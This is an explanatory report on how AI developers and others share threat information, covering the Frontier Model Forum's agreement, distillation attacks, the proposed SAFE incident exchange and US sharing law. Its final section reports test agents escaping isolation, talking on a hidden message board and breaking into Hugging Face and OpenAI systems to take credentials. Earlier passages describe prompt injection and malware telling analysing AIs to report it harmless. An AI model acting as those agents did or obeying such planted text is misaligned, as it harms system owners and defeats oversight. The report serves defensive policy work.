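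Companies can share such rules, but a technique number does not guarantee that a rule works well. A study of 144 Windows detection rules in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* found that ATT&CK labels did not show the depth or quality of detection. A shared rule should therefore come with its results, including how many attacks it caught and how many legitimate actions it flagged.

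Tests are probably the most useful thing to share about an agent's weakness. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that imitate prompt injection against a company's chatbot and let the tester choose the model. MITRE planned to publish the code. A clinic could run a test like this to learn whether its own agent has a weakness found at another clinic, without seeing that clinic's files or the developer's logs.

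Even a failed attack can be used as a test. In June 2025 Check Point, a security company, found malicious software containing an instruction for any AI analysing it to report it as harmless. The instruction did not work on the models Check Point tried. McHugh argues for recording the technique anyway, because a later attacker may word the instruction better.

A working test can also be used as an attack, so its owner may have to limit who receives it until developers have improved their defences. A developer could also train its model to pass that one test while other wordings of the attack still succeeded. To guard against this, a tester can keep the attacker's goal fixed and change the wording, hiding place or route one at a time, which is easier when the record stores each in a separate field.

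## Exchange among rival developers, March 2025 to August 2026

Criminals and spies can move from one developer's model to another's, so what one company learns about an attacker may be useful to its competitors. But competitors are the companies it least wants to tell about its own weaknesses. On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share such information.

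### The Forum's agreement

The Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it spent about a year with the companies' experts and lawyers working out what they could share and what legal protection they needed. The agreement covers three categories of information:

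- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples are poisoned training data and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might share who the attacker could be, the route of attack or indicators.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

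The Forum deliberately limits sharing to information about serious risks to national security or public safety that are distinctive to the most advanced models, so a wave of ordinary spam written with a chatbot would probably not qualify.

The agreement also limits how recipients may use shared information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief of 12 May, lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security. They include improving threat detection, testing a model and training it to close a known safety gap. A company that receives a rival's jailbreak may therefore test its own model against it, but may not use it to win the rival's customers. This limit is hard to enforce because outsiders can't easily tell why a company changed its model or its sales pitch.

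Agent threats fit the three categories unevenly. Attacks on agents fit well, because prompt injection manipulates a model with hostile input. Misuse is harder to place, because the Forum defines threats as attacks on models, and the thieves in the invented hospital case used an agent to attack hospitals. Developer A could share the cover story that got its agent to cooperate, as a way around safeguards, and perhaps details of the accounts that used it. Its list of forty hospitals fits none of the categories. If an agent breaks into a system unprompted, its developer could share the case as a flaw or as evidence of autonomy, but the Forum's examples do not include such incidents.

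The Forum acts as a go-between. Before the agreement, it tried out the idea by telling researchers about related work at other member companies that was being published anyway, including Anthropic's work on several jailbreaks and OpenAI's threat intelligence reports. For the agreement, the Forum built a legal and technical system for confidential exchange that also protects trade secrets and is meant to keep the companies within antitrust law. Its announcements do not describe the software, the record format or any deadline, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly a warning reaches the other five companies.

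### What the members exchanged

In November 2025, eight months after the announcement, the details of how the agreement was implemented and used were still unclear, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to build data sets for testing models and to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which can serve both legitimate and dangerous purposes. For example, a hospital's security staff may need to know how a flaw in their file-transfer server works, but thieves could use the same information. If each developer decided alone how much to explain, attackers could look for the most permissive one.

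By May, the Forum had credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" at its member companies, but it gave no numbers and described no specific improvement. The claim is plausible, since a jailbreak that works on one model may well work on another, but it comes from the organization that runs the exchange. The Forum has not reported how often a tip from one member led another to an attacker it had missed. The items it lists are mostly weaknesses and test material, so the evidence that the six companies share information about how models fail is stronger than the evidence that they share information about who is attacking.

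Companies can also use their safety frameworks, which are their published policies for managing catastrophic risks, to promise to share threat intelligence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The median for risk governance, which includes transparency, was 20%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75% for governance.

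The governance score also covers audits, board oversight and decision-making, so it is only a rough guide to how firmly companies promise to share. The wording of their frameworks is probably a better guide. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. A company that promised to share threats "as appropriate" could share nothing and still claim to have kept its promise. Companies also have a legal reason to be vague, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

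Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, which may differ from practice, so low scores don't prove that companies share little. The Forum's members may share more under their confidential agreement than their frameworks require.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum argues in its May brief that people often confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Information sharing is usually voluntary and continuous, and each party both gives and receives. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after an event that meets a set definition, usually because a law or an order requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering, often before anyone knows exactly what happened. In the hospital case, developer A shares information when it tells developer B about the thieves' cover story. The hospital reports an incident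 when it notifies its regulator. Developer A responds to the incident by closing the accounts, and the hospital responds by taking its server offline.

These distinctions matter because a company's lawyers would probably advise it to say nothing if telling a rival about a flaw could trigger a legal duty to report it. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that short deadlines lead to unreliable reports if they assume that a company already knows the cause, and that an office receiving reports may not have the staff to act on them. In slides of the same title, which it presented at a NIST workshop two days later, the Forum described itself as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

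The Forum thinks voluntary channels are generally better for near misses. It worries that a very broad duty to report could make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones and make companies more reluctant to share early signs of trouble. Both concerns are reasonable, but the Forum represents companies that would have to report, and its voluntary channel has only six members. A near miss that one member shares there could improve all six companies' models without any hospital, cloud host or government hearing of it.

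### Distillation attacks

The clearest public case of rival developers tracking a common adversary is their effort to detect the copying of their models. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a more capable one. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* explains that the technique is common and becomes "adversarial" when an outsider covertly uses it on another company's model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an issue brief on adversarial distillation from 23 February 2026. Six weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors.

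RoboRhythms' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Just United Against Chinese AI Theft* reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its models by three Chinese companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged roughly 670 exchanges, which over a few months could look like ordinary use by a busy customer. The copying becomes obvious only when an investigator links the accounts.

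An invented case shows how a second developer can help. A company that wants to copy models opens 900 accounts with developer A and 700 with developer B. A notices that 300 of its accounts send maths problems with the same oddly worded instruction and all pay through one reseller. It sends B the wording and the reseller's name. B finds 250 accounts that match both, links 200 more to them through shared internet addresses, and sends those addresses to A, which uses them to find more of the 900. Neither developer has to show the other its honest customers' prompts or the design of its model.

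A wrong match could do a lot of damage. A university that tests models on a standard set of questions might also send the same wording from many accounts. If three of the largest developers acted on one mistaken tip, the university could lose access to all their models at once. Developers that jointly turn away a competitor also face an antitrust risk.

Money helps explain why the rivals cooperated. US authorities estimate that adversarial distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in revenue each year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. A cheap copy of developer B's model can also take customers from developer A, so A gains by warning B even if B never returns the favour. Developers therefore have much less reason to use others' warnings without sharing their own.

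By the same reasoning, distillation is weaker evidence of how developers would handle agent threats. When thieves use two developers' models against hospitals, the hospitals and their patients bear most of the loss, so one developer gains much less by warning the other. But investigators can use the same method to link criminals' accounts. OpenAI found that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation, which suggests that linking accounts would often be worthwhile.

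### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026 a much larger group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for incidents with AI agents. The chipmaker NVIDIA had launched the alliance on 27 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in just over a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Hugging Face, Cisco, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA and Red Hat led the drafting of the proposal.

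The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a process modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential scheme that helps the aviation industry learn from failures. Members report incidents and near misses in confidence, SAFE makes sure that affected organisations hear of them, and analysts look for safeguards that keep failing. The aim is to learn from incidents rather than assign blame.

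According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report events including an AI system entering or exploiting someone else's system without permission, a breach of confidential information, and an agent continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorized. Members would also report certain near misses.

Suppose a company tells its agent to attack a mock payroll server as a test. Someone has left the test network connected to the internet, and the agent enters a real accounting firm's server. The company notices on a Monday. Under the draft, it would have to:

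- tell the accounting firm as soon as possible;
- send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days, so by Friday;
- publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate;
- report on its repairs within 90 days.

Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. According to the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so the company would have to report the break-in even if the agent thought the real server was part of the test.

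This timetable partly answers the Forum's objection to short deadlines, as long as SAFE does not expect the first report to explain the cause. SAFE also blurs the Forum's distinction between sharing and reporting, because companies would join voluntarily but would then have to report defined events to a private body by fixed dates. This may be an advantage, since under a purely voluntary agreement a member can decide that none of its incidents is worth mentioning, and the other members may never learn of them.

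Members would keep the prompts, tool calls, permissions and other records of an incident. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, compared the agent's harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison works if a cooperative company runs the harness, but the hospital thieves could run their own and delete its records. SAFE is therefore better suited to attacks on agents and break-ins that agents commit unprompted than to misuse.

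SAFE's reviews would cover the tools, the monitoring, the people in charge and the suppliers as well as the model. According to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026), one question in the draft is whether a cloud host or testing partner had undermined a safeguard the operator relied on. In the payroll case, the company and its host may each have assumed that the other had cut off internet access. If several members reported the same misunderstanding, SAFE could recommend blocking all outgoing connections by default, listing the targets an agent may contact, and stopping the agent automatically when its permission is in doubt. It might also publish tests and detection rules for other companies to use.

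Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that near misses could be the most valuable reports, because the public rarely learns of an agent that probes a boundary and fails (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). If a firewall had kept the agent out of the accounting firm's server, the accounting firm would probably have noticed nothing, and other companies with the same fault in their test networks would have had no warning.

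The SAFE draft proposes independent governance by representatives of different groups, so that no single company controls the findings. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". On 2 September the Open Secure AI Alliance moved from NVIDIA to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. SAFE was still a draft then, and the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists it as the current request for comments, so there are no results to judge yet.

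### A closed club or an open exchange

The Forum's agreement and SAFE differ in almost every respect:

| | Forum agreement | SAFE, as drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Six large developers | Developers, companies that use AI, cloud hosts, toolmakers, researchers, infrastructure operators |
| What they share | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Incidents and certain near misses |
| When | When a member chooses | First report within four business days |
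| Who learns of it | Other members | SAFE and affected parties; later the public, in part |
| State | In use | Draft |

A report is more likely to leak when more organisations receive it. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking it, a report to five other organisations would leak about 5% of the time, and a report to 119 others about 70% of the time (1 − 0.99¹¹⁹ ≈ 0.70). SAFE could avoid most of this risk if only its analysts saw the full report and other members received just the lessons. Members would then have to trust SAFE itself, and whether they can will depend heavily on how independent its governance turns out to be. A central store of incident reports would also be an attractive target for thieves.

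SAFE offers no formal legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details, but Julien Soriano, NVIDIA's deputy security chief, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. However, companies risk much less by joining an alliance than by admitting a failure, and few of the people who joined the pandemic coalition's group for submitting indicators ever submitted any.

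The Forum does not include victims. In the hospital case, developers A and B could use it to link the thieves' accounts, but not to learn which hospitals the thieves had entered. SAFE could add the hospitals' logs and the cloud host's records if those organisations joined.

The most serious gap in SAFE's membership is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance when it published the draft. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* still listed OpenAI and Anthropic as absent in September. Those two companies' models carried out the break-ins that preceded the proposal. Without the two companies, SAFE would hear of similar cases mainly from victims, who don't have the prompts. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* shows that Microsoft and Amazon belong to both groups, but they can't supply their rivals' records.

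Commercial rivalry may be part of the reason. The alliance's website calls open models "foundational" to secure AI, and NVIDIA both publishes open models and sells chips to run them. Companies that mainly sell access to closed models may not want to endorse that position just to share incident reports. The move to the Linux Foundation could make joining easier for them.

The Forum leaves out all Chinese developers and smaller developers such as Mistral, which has joined the alliance. An attacker can switch to any of their models. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models, and is looking into sharing with governments. Chinese developers presumably have records of attackers too, but the dispute over distillation makes an exchange with them unlikely soon.

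The Frontier Model Forum's exchange and SAFE could complement each other. The Forum's six members could share a working jailbreak among themselves while they repair their models, and SAFE could later publish a safer test for everyone else. The Forum wants its exchange to work with other channels as they emerge, but it has not announced a link with SAFE.

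## Legal protection for sharing and its lapses, 2015 to December 2026

A company that tells others about an attacker takes a legal risk. The customer whose account it describes may sue over privacy, someone may accuse it of colluding with rivals, and a regulator may use the report against it. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) removes much of this risk for companies that share threat data, including through bodies such as ISACs and the Frontier Model Forum. But Congress wrote the Act with ordinary cyber attacks in mind and gave it an end date, and it has lapsed twice since September 2025.

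### What the Act covers

The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) gives the first term a wider meaning than analysts do. An indicator is any information necessary to describe or identify an attacker's scanning or remote control of machines, a vulnerability, a method of getting past a security control, a way of tricking a legitimate user into helping, or the harm an incident caused. A technique can therefore be an indicator in law. The definition also covers any other attribute of a threat, but only if no other law prohibits disclosing it.

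A "cybersecurity threat" is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. The definition excludes actions that the First Amendment protects and actions that only breach consumer terms of service or a consumer licence.

A defensive measure detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability. In the invented hospital case, a rule blocking the thieves' upload domain would qualify. A program that broke into the thieves' server to delete the stolen files would not, because the definition excludes measures that enter or damage other people's systems without their consent.

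The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets a company monitor its own systems for a cybersecurity purpose, and share indicators with other companies or the government, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Before sharing an indicator, the company must look for and remove personal information not directly related to the threat, or use software that does so. The duty is fairly light because it covers only information the company knows to be personal at the time. Developer B, for example, could describe the medical files that the thieves sorted but would have to remove the patients' names.

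Companies that receive an indicator must obey any lawful restriction the sender placed on it. This gives some legal force to Traffic Light Protocol labels, which otherwise depend on trust.

### What the protections are worth

The main protection is against lawsuits. Under the U.S. Code, a court must promptly dismiss a suit against a company for monitoring or sharing that complied with the Act. To be protected when sharing with the federal government, a company normally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's process, which can accept email, web forms and automated feeds. The exceptions are follow-up talks about an indicator the company has already shared and a regulated company's talks with its own regulator about a threat. A developer that first shared an indicator by emailing a contact at the NSA might therefore have permission to share it but no protection if a customer sued.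 The president can name a second agency to run such a process, but not the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA.

The other protections concern what the government does with the information. Agencies must withhold it from public records requests, and sharing it does not waive trade secrets or legal privilege. Regulators may not use it against a company's lawful activities, but they may draw on it when writing new cybersecurity rules.

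Federal agencies may use shared indicators for cybersecurity, to respond to specific threats of death or serious physical or economic harm, to protect children, and to prosecute certain crimes, including computer fraud and espionage. Under the U.S. Code, what a company sends to Homeland Security also goes to the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A company should therefore assume that federal prosecutors can read its report.

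The Act creates no duty to share information or warn anyone, so Developer A would not break it by telling no one about the 28 hospitals still on the thieves' list.

### Four items from an investigation

The Act clearly covers the internet address behind a malicious account if the attacker used it to scan or control machines. The company does not have to remove the address, even though it can point to a person, because it is directly related to the threat. If the attacker was using a stolen API key, the company should probably remove the account holder's name, because that person is a victim. The Act would not cover the address of a consumer who only broke the developer's rules, for example by sharing an account with friends.

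A jailbreak prompt is harder to classify because its status depends on what the safeguard was protecting. A hidden instruction that makes an agent email out a client's file gets past a control on data, so it is covered. A prompt that gets a model to write a program for breaking into hospital servers is probably covered too, if a model's refusal counts as a security control. But a prompt that extracts instructions for making a biological weapon defeats a safeguard that protects people, not information systems, so it may not count as an indicator. The Frontier Model Forum's members also exchange information on that danger. They can do so without the Act if no other law forbids it, but they may not have its legal protections.

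Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that they should still be updated to include threats such as distillation attacks. A company that copies a model in this way, through thousands of false accounts, deceives the developer but receives only answers that the model gives to any customer, so it is debatable whether this harms the "confidentiality" of anything or is just a breach of contract.

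It is doubtful that a whole transcript of a user's session qualifies, although parts of it usually will. The Act covers what is *necessary* to describe a threat. In developer A's records, that would include the thieves' cover story, the program the agent wrote and the list of target hospitals, but not unrelated conversation in the same session or stolen records that the thieves pasted in. The safest course is to share only the relevant passages, though this removes some of the context that investigators want. The company also has to check its promises to customers, because the Act leaves contracts and terms of service in force.

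An agent's unprompted break-in seems to fit the Act's definition of a threat, which requires an unauthorised effort against a system and does not mention a malicious person. A lawyer could argue that "effort" implies someone's intent, and there appears to be no ruling on this. The technical facts are the easiest to share: the address the agent came from, the flaw it used and what it took. The agent's task, the layout of the test and the staff's decisions may explain the failure better, but they fit less clearly within the Act's list of information that can be shared.

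Even where the Act covers the report, it protects a developer much less if the developer's own agent caused the harm. It bars lawsuits over sharing the information, but a server's owner can still sue over the agent's break-in. Its limit on regulators protects only lawful activities, and unauthorised access may not be lawful. The government may also use the shared information to prosecute computer fraud.

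### Giving users' content to the government

Older privacy law also restricts what developers can hand over. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store communications for the public from disclosing the contents to anyone, with listed exceptions. A company may give other customer records, such as names and IP addresses, to another company, but it may give them to the government only if it receives a legal order or an exception applies. Under this law, developer A could tell developer B who held the thieves' accounts more easily than it could tell the FBI.

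Congress wrote the 1986 law with email and rented computing in mind, and how far it covers conversations with a chatbot is debatable. For a company that stores or processes customers' data, whether the ban on disclosing contents applies depends partly on whether the company may look at those contents for its own purposes. A cautious developer would assume that the ban applies.

The emergency exception allows, but does not require, a company to give contents or records to the government when it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. If the thieves were about to shut down the systems of an intensive care unit, developer A could send their prompts to the FBI immediately. Theft of a supplier list would not meet this test, and spying on a ministry usually would not either. Another exception lets a company disclose what it must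 to protect its own rights or property. This exception is more useful when someone attacks the developer than when a customer uses the developer's model to attack a hospital. Otherwise the police need a legal order, which for contents is usually a warrant.

While the 2015 Act is in force, its permission to share overrides these limits for information that fits one of the specific kinds of indicator. Developer A could give the government the thieves' method of attack, even if it learned the method from their prompts. It is less certain that it could share their billing details, which probably fit only the final category. That category excludes anything that another law prohibits disclosing. If the 2015 Act lapses, the override ends too and the 1986 law applies in full. Sharing also reduces the privacy of honest users, whether or not the law permits it.

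### Rivals and antitrust law

The 2015 Act also lets competitors exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help each other investigate a threat, without breaking antitrust law. But under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or competitive plans.

Two developers that share the addresses of people who steal from hospitals should be legally safe. If they share the names of companies they suspect of distillation, the list might look like a customer list, and if both then ban a competitor, the bans might look like a boycott. Each developer would be legally safer if it checked the tip against its own records and decided separately whether to close an account.

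Talks about the pace of AI development are well outside the exemption. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

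The suit over the slowdown could make lawyers nervous about meetings between companies that share threat intelligence, particularly if a discussion of dangerous capabilities turns to release dates. But a ruling would not decide whether two companies may exchange an attacker's address.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. For threat intelligence, guidance would usefully supplement the 2015 Act, which already contains an exemption. If the Act lapsed, guidance would be a weak substitute, because companies would know what regulators intend to do but customers could still sue them.

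### Private meetings with officials

The 2015 Act protects specific items of information, such as indicators, but a frank conversation often includes other things. A developer might want to tell officials that its monitoring failed for a week and that it does not yet know why. Few companies would admit such a failure in public, but if officials regularly bring companies together to ask for their advice, the Federal Advisory Committee Act may require open meetings and public records.

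For almost two decades, banks, utilities and other operators could discuss weaknesses with officials in private through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security had exempted from open-meeting rules. The department ended the council in March 2025. Companies could still send indicators under the 2015 Act, but they lost the legal setting for much of the discussion that helps explain what those indicators mean.

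The council's successor, ANCHOR-CI, has to keep such discussions private to replace what CIPAC offered. For agent threats, it also needs AI developers to take part, because they hold the agents' records. But when meetings are private, outsiders cannot check whether companies are using them to lobby for weaker rules.

### Two lapses and a series of short extensions

The 2015 Act ran for ten years, to 30 September 2025. Congress failed to renew it in time, and it lapsed for about six weeks during a government shutdown. A spending law in November revived it until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days until 3 February, when President Trump signed another spending law that extended it to 30 September 2026, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026).

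That extension made no substantive changes to the Act, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, so its definitions still predated AI agents. On 2 September 2026, before the Act could expire a third time, the president signed the stopgap funding law described in the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The law extended the Act to 11 December, when government funding was also due to run out.

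A lapse removes the special permission to share and the legal protections for doing so, but it does not make sharing illegal. Companies keep their protection for anything they shared before the lapse. A company that shared an indicator in October 2025 would be protected by the law only if Congress later backdated it. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that the February renewal applied retroactively from 30 September 2025. Backdating protects companies that took the risk of sharing during the lapse, but it comes too late to influence those whose lawyers told them not to share.

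It is unclear how much sharing the lapses prevented, and nobody seems to have counted the reports that companies decided not to send. During the first lapse, Cybersecurity Dive reported fears among officials, executives and security experts that the government was receiving less information from companies. Daniel said in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change", but that the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Both accounts could be right, because Daniel mostly deals with companies that already have contracts, staff and habits for sharing, while a developer setting up its first channel still has to persuade its lawyers.

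### The fight over a long renewal

On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups asked the leaders of the armed services committees to put a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law in the annual defence bill. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) quotes their argument that AI systems can find and exploit flaws "at machine speed", so defenders have to share faster and need legal certainty to do so. On 12 November, the White House's AI task force discussed how infrastructure operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to a Reuters report cited in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

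The argument about certainty is strong, because a company can spend months negotiating a data-sharing agreement and has little reason to start if the legal basis may disappear before it finishes. The argument about speed is weaker, since a long renewal would not by itself speed up warnings. It would also not resolve the doubts about jailbreaks and distillation. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal of the present text, which would give Congress time to add the types of information that AI companies need to share. Congress could amend a ten-year law too, but it might not do so without a deadline.

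Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal. He wants it to include an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Paul gave Roll Call the example of officials sending the FBI to Twitter's headquarters and said, "That would become illegal." He is angry mainly about CISA's efforts under President Biden to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work infringed free speech.

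Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the Act with the agency, which has the same initials. The Act's text supports Peters. It excludes protected speech from its definition of a threat, limits what agencies may do with indicators, and forbids them to force companies to share. But the two are connected, because the agency, which Paul distrusts, runs the channel through which companies send their indicators. Paul may also be using the Act as leverage because others need it to pass. The Trump administration has asked for a renewal without such conditions.

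A long renewal otherwise has wide support. Peters has sponsored two bipartisan bills to extend the Act through fiscal year 2035, and the House Homeland Security Committee unanimously backed its own bill in 2025. The House version of the defence bill included a ten-year renewal, but the Senate version did not. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Even if that text renewed the Act, the president would have had to sign it by 11 December to prevent another lapse.

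The House therefore prepared a separate stopgap funding bill. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, reported on 8 December that the bill would keep the government open until 19 March 2027 and extend the Act. The House planned to vote the next day, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and Democratic leaders supported the bill. Senate leaders were trying to attach a farm bill, a surveillance programme and other priorities to a larger package, according to Newsday's *The House tees up a short-term government funding bill* (2026). On 9 December, less than three days before the Act was due to expire, the two chambers had not yet agreed.

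A long renewal should become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Paul loses the chair. Maggie Hassan, the Democrat whom Matishak expects to take over the committee, co-sponsored Peters's original ten-year bill.

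## Break-ins by the developers' own agents in 2026 and who was told when

The 2015 Act allows a company to warn others about a break-in but does not oblige it to. In 2026 several developers faced that choice after their own agents broke into outsiders' systems without being told to. These cases are a good test of alerting because the developer already had records of what its agent did, so any delay came from not looking at them, not understanding them or not telling anyone.

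| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to victim | Notice to government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI recognised its agents on 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; any notice from OpenAI: unclear | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI by 12 August | 10 September | 10 September, as the victim was a government agency | 24 September |
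| Four break-ins by Anthropic's models | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July to 9 September |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of an Anthropic model | July | Unclear | Unclear | The tester was a government body | By 6 August |
| Visa applications by an Anthropic test model | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By mid-October | By 16 October |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. Only the first two cases have dates clear enough to measure the delays.

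### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found they had the same case

In July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI said that agents reached the internet on 8 July and, from 11 to 13 July, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people publish AI models and data sets. The agents ran their own commands on 41 servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

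Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring software used a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face later dated the agents' first action to 9 July and their last to 13 July, after its staff had cut off network access. OpenAI counts from the first compromise of production systems, which probably explains its later starting date.

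Hugging Face, the victim, then had to analyze more than 17,000 logged events, most of them failed attempts, according to Fortune (2026). It used AI agents, which did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

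Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement when it published its notice on 16 July. It had worked out that the intruder was a system of autonomous agents, apparently built on software for security research, but it did not know which model the agents used. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* cites a Reuters report that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI recognised its own agents.

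OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, read the notice and asked on 17 July whether the attacker had touched its data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged agents breaking into the company's own research systems, and staff began to stop the tests. Investigators found an account on an outside service where the agents had stored files. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them.

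Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its records. The companies therefore had three matches of different kinds, whereas a single matching address, as in the invented hospital case, would have been weak evidence. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that its own agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

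The two companies had been in contact since 17 July without realising that they were investigating the same attack. Hugging Face's public notice gave no server names or accounts that OpenAI could have checked against its own systems. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the OpenAI server name, so the companies may not have been able to make the connection immediately. But if they had compared records on the 17th, OpenAI might have stopped the tests before the 19th, when agents got into its cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets.

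### The earlier warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had signs of trouble weeks before the break-in. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents that should have been isolated were exchanging notes. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the compromise of Hugging Face, a security tool reported suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to agents in the hacking test, but the staff on call let the test continue.

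On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator access to Artifactory, the program that supplied the agents with software packages. They took it offline and made repairs, and on 6 July they reported a flaw to its maker, JFrog. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledged that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time how important the message board was.

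OpenAI therefore had a problem sharing information internally before it had one with Hugging Face. One team had seen the agents communicate and others had seen the alert and the damaged server, but nobody with the power to stop the tests seems to have put these facts together. Legal protection for sharing between companies would not have helped with this internal problem.

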